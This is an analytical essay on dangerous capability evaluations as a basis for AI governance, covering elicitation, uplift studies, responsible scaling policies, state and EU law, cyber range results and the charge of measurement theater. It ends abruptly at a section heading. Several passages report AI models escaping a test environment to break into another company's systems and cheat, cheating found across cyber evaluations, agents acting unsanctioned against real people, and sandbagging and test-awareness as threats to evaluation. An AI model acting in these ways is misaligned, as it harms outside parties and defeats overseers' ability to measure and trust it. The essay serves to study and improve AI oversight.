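# Critiques of dangerous capability evaluation as a governance strategy

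## How capability tests came to govern AI releases

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and sometimes bring in third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test a company's models or examine its practices. Evaluation-based governance is the use of test results, under rules or company policies, to determine what a developer may train, use internally or release, and with which safeguards.

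The approach took shape in 2023. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed basing decisions about training and release on tests for dangerous capabilities. In September, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a template for companies willing to make commitments in advance. Within three years, the European Union and three American states had written versions of the idea into law. Its critics hold very different views. Some think AI is far too dangerous for tests to contain, some think the dangers are speculative, and some share the aim but doubt the tests.

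### A biology test from start to finish

A test begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and what now stops them. In METR's illustration, someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous pathogen today, and lack of expertise holds other people back. A language model that guided a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols would remove that obstacle. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists what evaluators should then specify: the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the physical constraints that remain. Evaluators can't assess the risk without specifying the actor, because the same model poses a different risk in the hands of a novice than in a state laboratory.

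Evaluators next choose a task to stand in for making a pathogen, since they can't ask volunteers to make one. In one study that CSIS describes, people without expertise tried to write a feasible protocol for viral recovery (producing live virus from genetic material), some with a frontier model and others with only the internet.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Evaluators choose how to phrase the question, whether to show the model worked examples, which tools it may use and how much text it may generate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats these choices as parts of the evaluation, and a score means little to anyone who does not know them. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers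 showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. When a study uses human participants, they do much of the eliciting, and people with more time or practice might have got more out of the same model. A model whose safety training makes it refuse questions about pathogens will also score badly on them, even if it knows the answers. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advise testing throughout development, not only at the end.

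The study measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other means they have. Participants with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. How much this odds ratio raises the success rate depends on the internet-only group's rate. If 10 percent of that group had succeeded (odds of 1 to 9), the model group's rate would be about 34 percent. If 2 percent had succeeded, it would be about 9 percent.

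CSIS also reports a trial that tested laboratory work rather than written protocols. AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the 153 participants completed the multistage task. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, so the two results are compatible, but they could lead a developer to different decisions.

The decision depends on a capability threshold, the level of a capability at which a policy or law calls for a response. For bioweapons, METR sketched two conditions. The developer must prevent users from getting the model's help with such a weapon, through monitoring, usage restrictions or very reliable refusals, and it must protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) so that no malicious actor can steal them. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights,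 it should protect them as far as possible and stop developing further models with such capabilities until it can secure them. This is an if-then commitment, which means that if a model shows capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, or work stops until it is.

In practice, companies have acted on inconclusive test results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than it may seem, because a model's success at a task shows that it can do at least that much, but a failure rarely shows that it can do no more.

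### Benchmarks, propensities and safeguards

A general benchmark measures how well a model performs a set of tasks. Many models score highly on biology exams, which is evidence that they know biology. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to know how much that knowledge would help a particular person who wants to do harm, which is why the study above needed a comparison group with only the internet.

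A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues, who call these alignment evaluations, built their proposal around this distinction. A single evaluation can produce evidence of both, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill, but it also produced evidence about propensity that nobody had planned to collect.

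Policies rely on capability partly because propensity is harder to establish. If a model does not object to being shut down in a test, that gives little assurance about how it would behave with a real chance to avoid shutdown, and evaluators cannot test every situation. As an interim precaution, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

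A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and monitoring withstand a determined attempt to get around them. Capability testers usually prefer to test the model without those protections, because someone who stole the weights could remove them. A release decision may need both capability tests, to establish how strong the safeguards must be, and safeguard tests, to establish whether they are that strong.

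### From proposal to law

Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted testing at every stage. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller models to try to forecast what the bigger one could do. During the run, it would test at regular intervals and delay or pause the work if a result was worrying enough. Deployment would then widen gradually as evidence of safety built up. In a mature system, an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky run. The researchers also called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in results could lead companies to release risky models.

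METR's template turned the proposal into a policy that a company could adopt. A good policy would state the limits at which observations would show that scaling had become unsafe, the protections it relies on, how evaluations are done, how the company will respond if a model passes the limits, and how it will be held accountable. Part of the appeal was political, because people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought worry was premature could both agree to stop if the tests found danger and carry on if they did not, provided, as METR put it, that "the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" As an exception, a developer that judged its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies might continue if it openly declared that its own scaling was no longer safe.

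METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough and presented them as practice for regulation. A month after publication, it edited the page because readers worried that it was offering such policies as a substitute for regulation. By then Anthropic had published the first such policy, built around a scale of "AI Safety Levels", according to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated broadly similar documents in 2025, and add that most such risk management remains voluntary.

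Carro and colleagues credit the EU with the first government mandate for evaluating general-purpose AI. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate the risks. The Act sets no score that would bar a model from the market, though the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show compliance, attaches a firmer consequence. Signatories set their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and commit to proceed only if they judge that the risk meets them. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model.

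The American state laws stop short of that. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The state Senate's engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The developer must also publish summaries of its assessments and their results with each new model. The developer therefore chooses the test, the threshold and the response. A company whose framework included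 no commitment to pause could apparently release a model that had crossed the company's own threshold, as long as it applied the mitigations it had described and did not mislead anyone about them.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let developers decide how to test for risk and require them to disclose their approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) summarises the duty as one to assess and disclose how a developer identifies, evaluates and manages risk. Its list of common obligations includes no prescribed test and no result that bars a release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design for California, arguing that because companies hold much of the expertise, the state should let them devise their practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The law firm Akerman, writing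 before Illinois acted, saw no clear mechanism yet in California or New York for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, which covers whether the developer complied with the law and followed its framework, but not whether the tests in that framework were good.

Federal policy is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up optional government vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. In a White House accord on September 29, 2026, six companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee oversee those controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no regulatory requirements,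 and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no common auditor or testing method. The signatories promise to fix the issues they find, but the accord does not commit them to holding back a model in the meantime.

The EU's voluntary code is the only one of these instruments that directly ties a bad result to a decision not to proceed, and even under the code, the company sets the threshold.

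### Five premises

The case for governing by test results rests on five claims:

1. *Validity*: the test tracks the danger. A feasible protocol on paper has to mean that a novice really is closer to a pathogen.
2. *Elicitation*: a failed attempt shows inability. This asks evaluators to treat a lower bound as if it were an upper one. Weak prompting can break the inference. So can sandbagging, which is performance below true ability, whether the developer or the model brings it about, and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.
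3. *Timing*: the result comes before the harm. Developers need a safety buffer, a distance between the level at which a test triggers action and the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. Some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, so tests on smaller models may give no notice of them.
4. *Response*: someone acts on the result. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in 2026.
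5. *Sufficiency*: the action is enough. METR itself worried that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones pressed on.

Which premises matter most depends on the test result. If a model shows a dangerous capability, elicitation has worked, but the capability may not pose a real threat, and the response may be inadequate. A decision to release a model because it showed no such capability depends heavily on whether evaluators elicited what the model can do and tested for the right threat.

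Most critiques target one of these links. Some critics accuse developers of measurement theater, which means running and reporting tests as if the results informed a decision when they cannot. That charge begins with validity. The argument that rules distort the tests they rely on concerns both validity and elicitation. Doubts about early warning concern timing, and the record of release decisions bears on response. Sufficiency is mostly denied by advocates of structural measures, which are rules such as compute caps, liability and licensing that apply to developers without depending on a test result.

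Other critics could accept all five premises and still object. Some object to the cost of testing, which may fall hardest on small firms and so invite regulatory capture, in which a rule comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. Others object to the political effect, because testing can become safety-washing, the use of safety work to win trust or permission that the work does not justify. Others object to the choice of harms. Shevlane and colleagues focused on harms that would kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They excluded harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, as well as risks that arise mainly from how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces.

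## The case that tests are the best evidence available

Defenders of evaluation-based governance argue that tests are better than the alternatives, so they don't need all five premises to hold without exception. Companies will keep deciding whether to release models, and governments whether to intervene. Each decision rests on some belief about what a model can do, and if test results don't inform that belief, weaker evidence will. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments already rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. On this view, a critic who shows that a test is flawed still has to say what evidence would be better.

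METR makes a version of this argument in describing its mission. It argues that humanity could lose control of AI systems, even though most people don't want that, because decision-makers don't see the danger coming or because some see it but fail to coordinate to avert it. Events might also move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. METR concludes that the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings" and ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk. It publishes its measurements so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions.

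This theory of change requires less of a test than an if-then commitment does, because no threshold has to trigger a response. Evidence that nobody acts on this year may still influence a government later, when it has more political support for acting. METR now lists its design for if-then policies among its past work. Its recent research also examines whether AI agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

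### Compute, expert opinion and incidents

A regulator could instead look at training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure but is only a proxy for danger. Bengio and colleagues note that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so two models with similar training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

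Expert opinion can address the exact danger in question, but experts disagree, and more discussion may not resolve their disagreement. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, argued in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that much of the debate over AI policy comes down to differing intuitions about the rate of progress. Painter sees this as part of the appeal of if-then commitments, because people can agree to them without first settling that dispute.

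Even experts with good data can misjudge the pace of AI progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI hacking skills since 2023, estimates the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months in November 2025, but had cut that estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could correct its estimates because it kept measuring, and forecasters who relied on intuition would have had less evidence to correct theirs.

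Nobody has to ask whether a real incident resembles the real world, which is a clear advantage over tests. But for the worst harms, the first clear incident may be what the policy was meant to prevent. Incidents can also go unreported. Bengio and colleagues say a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to assess how well current risk management works.

None of this establishes that a given test tracks danger. *METR Updates & Research Directions* (Barnes, 2024) says METR was aiming for an evaluation whose score would rise as models became more dangerous and whose absolute value would indicate when mitigations were needed. A score can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Some evidence suggests that cyber tests pick up a real trend. AISI calculated from METR's separate software tasks that task length was doubling every 4.2 months, close to AISI's own February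 figure. Neither figure shows the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Before 2026, people could reasonably disagree about whether an AI model could carry out a whole cyberattack on its own. Models were improving at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. But these challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains together dozens of steps across several machines.

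Argument couldn't settle the matter because the forecast depends heavily on how often a model succeeds at each step of an attack, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would finish about 19 percent of its attempts, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would finish about 3 percent. The calculation also doesn't apply to a model that can notice and repair its own mistakes.

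AISI built a simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones", to test models. The attacker begins with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, across about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) per attempt.

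| Reported | Model | Completed runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 |
| July–August 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 1 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports April results in which Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. By the summer, when the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), four publicly released models from other developers had already finished the range. The two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

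Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was twice as reliable as the older one, since a gap between three successes and six could easily be luck. But defenders say a positive result is hard to dismiss, because one complete run refutes the claim that no model can complete the task and leaves a record that skeptics can inspect step by step.

A skeptic can still question how much the result implies about real attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and the designers had built in a path to the goal. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had been given access, but said that it could not be sure about well-defended ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND,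 an American policy institute, argue that capabilities have outgrown the simpler settings and that tests should now include people who detect and counter the attack, although such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill.

### How far a result should move a belief

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. It runs a test that detects the capability 70 percent of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when it is absent.

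Of 1,000 models in this position, 300 would have the capability, and the test would detect it in 210 and miss it in 90. Of the 700 models without it, the test would wrongly flag 35 and clear 665. A positive result would therefore be correct in 210 of 245 cases, so the company should raise its estimate of the probability that its model has the capability from 30 percent to about 86 percent. A negative result would be wrong in 90 of 755 cases, so the company should lower its estimate to about 12 percent.

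Now suppose the evaluators prompted the model badly, or it held back, so that the test detects the capability only 20 percent of the time. The test would miss 240 of the 300 capable models and clear 665 of the others, so a negative result would lower the company's belief only slightly, to about 27 percent.

| | Detects 70% | Detects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the test | 30% | 30% |
| Belief after a positive result | 86% | 63% |
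| Belief after a negative result | 12% | 27% |

Even with the poor test, a positive result still doubles the company's belief. A positive result is informative because false alarms are rare, as they should be on a long task, since a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by chance. Cheating is a bigger worry than luck. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating behavior in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a loophole in a test may pass without the skill the test was meant to measure, so evaluators have to check how the model passed before they count the result.

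The figures in the example are invented, and the detection rate is the hardest of them to learn, because measuring it requires models that evaluators know from other evidence to have the capability. AISI's experience suggests that the rate can depend heavily on testing effort. The institute caps each of its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what recent models can do.

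In April, Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version reported in May completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A company that took the April failure as proof of inability would have been relying on an outdated result within weeks.

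Repeating a test helps only if the repeats fail for different reasons. If two independent tests each detect the capability 70 percent of the time and both come back negative, the company's estimate of the probability that the model has the capability would fall to about 4 percent. If both tests used the same weak prompts, the second negative result would add little to the first.

### Warning, response and institutions

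Defenders can learn from tests of the best closed models what attackers may soon be able to run without safeguards, because open-weight models trail them by only months. People can use a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor and withdraw it, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Kimi K3 roughly fits this pattern. It averaged 17 steps of the simulated attack, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months before. Defenders are getting less warning, though, since the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

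People other than the developers can respond to cyberattack risks. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on their defenses, and a firm can install security updates whether or not an AI company delays a release. The response premise is therefore easier to meet for cyberattacks than for dangers that ordinary organizations can do little about.

Testing can also change how a company behaves before it crosses any threshold, even if it never does. Painter said that managers easily treat safety and security as secondary to developing new products. A commitment that could one day halt development gives them a reason to hire in those areas early, and Painter reported seeing companies do so. This is an insider's impression rather than a measurement, and METR helps companies write these policies, but the mechanism is plausible. By February 2025, up to 20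 companies had signed commitments, first made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to write such policies.

Defenders usually concede that testing alone won't keep anyone safe, but argue that stricter regimes would need it too. A licensing authority has to decide whether an applicant's model is safe enough, and a government that has halted development has to decide when to let it resume. Both would need skilled testers, who take years to train. British and American officials agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and by that December they had examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. AISI publishes its testing software, and an international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice.

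These institutions are also learning how to run the tests without hurting anyone. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since changed the security of its testing environment. An institution that waited until an emergency to build such an environment would probably make the same mistakes at a worse time.

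Painter also saw that the system could fail if companies published long evaluation reports that no qualified outsider read, or if people mistook exploratory results for proof that a model lacks a capability. Painter wanted more peer review, and expected it to get harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. In one METR study, researchers designed tasks to take human experts eight hours, and models already performed about as well as the humans did in their first two hours.

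### From best available to good enough

Even if tests are the best evidence available, they may not be good enough to base a particular decision on. That depends on how bad the consequences would be if the decision were wrong.

If a safeguard would fully prevent the harm, the company with the 30 percent belief should adopt it whenever the chance that the model has the capability is greater than the safeguard's cost divided by the size of the harm. If the harm would be twice the cost, that threshold is 50 percent. Either version of the test can then determine the company's decision, because a positive result raises its belief above 50 percent and a negative result leaves it below.

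Whether a test can change the company's decision depends on how the harm compares with the cost of the safeguard. If the harm would be five times the cost, the threshold for installing the safeguard falls to 20 percent. The good test can still change the decision, because a negative result lowers the company's belief to 12 percent. The poor test cannot, because its two possible results leave the belief at 63 or 27 percent, both above the threshold. If the harm would be twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5 percent, and a single run of the good test makes no difference either, because even a negative result leaves the belief at 12 percent.

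Because the possible harms are very large, even a small risk will usually justify a safeguard with few drawbacks, and a single negative test result will rarely justify leaving it out. The companies that added protections in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make bioweapons were reasoning in roughly this way. Tests can contribute more when the response has major drawbacks, such as stopping development, because it takes a higher risk to justify that response, and a positive result can raise a company's estimate of the risk to that level. A defender of tests who accepts this can no longer hold that passing a test should be enough for release.

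Governments face the same question in the dispute over "evidence-based AI policy". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is irreplaceable but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence helped play down the urgency, delay regulation and protect industry. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and deliberate about the risks. They set out 15 regulatory goals to that end and find substantial room for progress in all seven jurisdictions they examine, including the United States, the EU and China.

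The advocates reply that acting on poor evidence can also harm people. They include Rishi Bommasani and nineteen colleagues, who published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* in 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while governments that wait may leave people exposed. The historical cases show that an industry can use requests for evidence as a delaying tactic, but not that every such request is one. It is therefore worth asking who is making the request and whether that party is helping to produce the evidence.

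The two camps are closer than their argument suggests. Casper and Bommasani both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which describes the dilemma but recommends no policy. Casper and colleagues' argument is compatible with testing, and a law requiring developers to test their models and publish the results would fit their first aim well. For evaluation-based governance, the important disagreement is about what should happen while the tests are still weak. If a government demands safeguards only after tests find a dangerous capability, the public bears the risk of whatever the tests miss. Requiring good evidence that a model is safe before release shifts the burden of that uncertainty to the developer, who may have to hold back harmless models.

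## Whether the tests measure danger: the charge of measurement theater

Measurement theater is a charge against how a developer uses a test. The charge is that the developer presents the test's result as a reason for its decision, even though no result the test could realistically produce would justify a different decision. Running such a test isn't theater in itself, and researchers may still have good reasons to do it.

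A company commits fraud if it falsifies or hides results, whereas every number in measurement theater may be true. It makes an honest error if it had good reason to trust a test that turned out to be misleading. If it admits that its tests can't settle the question and explains what else it relied on, it has acknowledged uncertainty. Because outsiders can't see a company's motives, the most useful question they can ask is which result would have changed its decision. If the company named such a result in advance and gave its reasons, it has at worst made an error, but if it can't name one, it is open to the charge of measurement theater, even if everyone who worked on the tests was sincere.

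### What an evaluator has to assume

Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that when a model fails proxy tasks, which stand in for real harms, a developer must make three assumptions to infer that the model is unlikely to be dangerous. They argue that developers should have to defend each assumption.

Relying on these tests assumes that the evaluators have covered the threats. A company that tests only for help with known viruses learns little about other routes to mass harm. Barnett and Thiergart think a company could perhaps justify this assumption for misuse, if its experts could find every route that an attacker would find. They see no comparable way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that no human has considered.

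The proxy tasks must also be valid. For a reassuring result, this means that anyone who could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. For an alarming result, success at the proxy must be nearly enough for success at the real task. Many biology tests come closer to meeting the first condition than the second. Anyone who can make a pathogen can probably answer questions about why a virology experiment failed, but many people who can answer them could not make a pathogen. Evaluators can use such a test to help rule out danger while models fail it, but the test loses most of its value once they pass.

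Finally, the evaluators must have elicited what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, also from 2024, describes a case where they hadn't. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows (bugs in which a program writes more data than it has reserved room for). Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The original score was therefore useless as a ceiling on what GPT-4 Turbo could do, though the higher scores don't show that the model was dangerous.

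Barnett and Thiergart conclude from these assumptions that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, a distinction that most later contributors to the debate take for granted. A failed test doesn't establish an upper bound because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete, and further training, new tools or examples in the prompt might turn failure into success.

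Taken literally, "cannot establish upper bounds" is too strong. A few failed attempts to write a working ten-line program are good evidence that a model can't take over a corporate network. The claim is more plausible for models that narrowly fail the tests, or that can do some parts of a dangerous task but not others. Barnett and Thiergart also concede that, for misuse, evaluators don't need to find a model's absolute limit, only to be better than attackers at getting it to do dangerous work. A company can help by giving evaluators a version without safety training and letting them train it further for the dangerous task, while keeping the weights away from everyone else. Evaluators lose this advantage if the company publishes the weights or someone steals them.

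Evaluators have no such standard when the worry is a misaligned model acting autonomously. The model might use abilities that they failed to find, or might deliberately do badly on the test. Further training can force a model to show a skill if humans have examples of it, but they have no examples of an attack that nobody has discovered. Propensity tests don't solve this problem, because a model that behaves well when it seems to be unobserved may have recognized the test.

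Barnett and Thiergart are equally doubtful about forecasts. A safety buffer works only if milder "precursor" abilities appear before dangerous ones. Nobody can currently show that precursors must appear first or measure how far ahead they would appear, and one underlying improvement might produce both kinds of ability at once.

Barnett and Thiergart's remedy is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Developers would publish their assumptions with a justification for each, outside experts would review them, and development would stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. This answers the charge of theater, since a developer would have to explain how its test results bear on its decision. But Barnett and Thiergart say themselves that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions well. A regulator who applied their rule strictly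 would halt work on the most capable systems, and one who didn't want that would have to accept weaker justifications. That would at least make the dispute more honest, because it would be about how weak a justification can be and still be acceptable.

### What twenty failures show

Even with perfect elicitation, a short run of failures proves less than it seems to. If a model's true success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, it will fail 20 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest success rate that 20 failures leave open at 95 percent confidence, set that probability to 0.05 and solve:

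*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A model with a success rate of about 14 percent would still fail all 20 attempts one time in 20. The highest success rate consistent with a run of failures falls slowly as evaluators add attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still open at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete the British institute's simulated network attack in ten tries, but its true completion rate could still have been as high as 26 percent. This matters because attackers can often retry. If a model succeeds 14 percent of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has roughly a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

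Running an automated test more often narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct a weak setup. Meta, which developed CyberSecEval 2, could have repeated its original GPT-4 Turbo test thousands of times and become very sure of a figure near 5 percent, without learning that a better setup would reach 71 percent. Many researchers also don't report statistical uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

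### Scores without reasons

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published evaluation reports in the first half of 2025. Critics complained that the companies listed scores, often high ones, and judged the models acceptable without explaining how the scores supported that judgment.

In its report on o3, OpenAI said that several biology evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its "High" risk threshold, but it treated o3 as still below that threshold. It gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, the point at which it stops separating strong models from each other. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put o3 below the threshold,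 or what scores would have put it above.

If beating the experts doesn't put a model over the threshold, it's hard to see which score on those tests would, so the case seems to meet the first part of the definition of theater. Whether it meets the second part is less clear, because OpenAI did publish a warning and may have relied on evidence it kept private. Readers can't tell whether this was theater or a reasonable judgment whose reasons were left out, and that is a serious fault in the report either way.

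Outsiders also had trouble judging elicitation. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, counting a single attempt. When it allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. In real use, people can often try several times and keep the best result, so the choice of how many attempts to count mattered more than most differences between models.

Later reports answer part of the complaint. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open coding model from Meta, compares the model's biology scores with those of other open models and of human experts. On a virology troubleshooting test and a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the model scored at or below the other open models, and about level with the experts. These results suggest an argument for release that outsiders can check, namely that an attacker could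 already download a model at least as good. A weakness of this argument is that if each developer measures its model against earlier open models, nobody ever has to show that those earlier models were safe.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These are supposed to explain how a model's capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, with outside review in some circumstances. The o3 report lacks this reasoning, and publishing it exposes a company to specific criticism.

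Practice across the industry is still uneven. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described no common standard for what goes into a report, and the article notes that companies sometimes give few details about how they reached their results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, disclosed that it had four business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted puts the time often needed for an independent evaluation at 20 or more business days. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce, who criticized the industry's transparency, also told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence companies have about safety. Short testing periods still limit how much of that evidence evaluators can gather.

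### The zone of ambiguity

In biology, a company could cite the quick tests as a reason for thinking the risk was low when models did worse than experts, but it can't now that models do better. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent.

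Anthropic calls the resulting position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests isn't enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. One should expect this ambiguity when tests measure skills that are necessary but far from sufficient for making a weapon.

Harder questions help somewhat. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that evaluators can no longer learn much from many benchmark tasks, but that a set of difficult tasks still separates models, and that recent gains are concentrated there. Those tasks can show that models are improving at things that might matter, but evaluators would need other evidence to say at what score a model could make a novice dangerous.

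Uplift studies come closer to measuring danger because they test people using models, not just models alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study covered eight sets of computer-based problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat the experts. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer.

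All of that happened at a keyboard. A novice who wants to make a virus also has to keep cells alive.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

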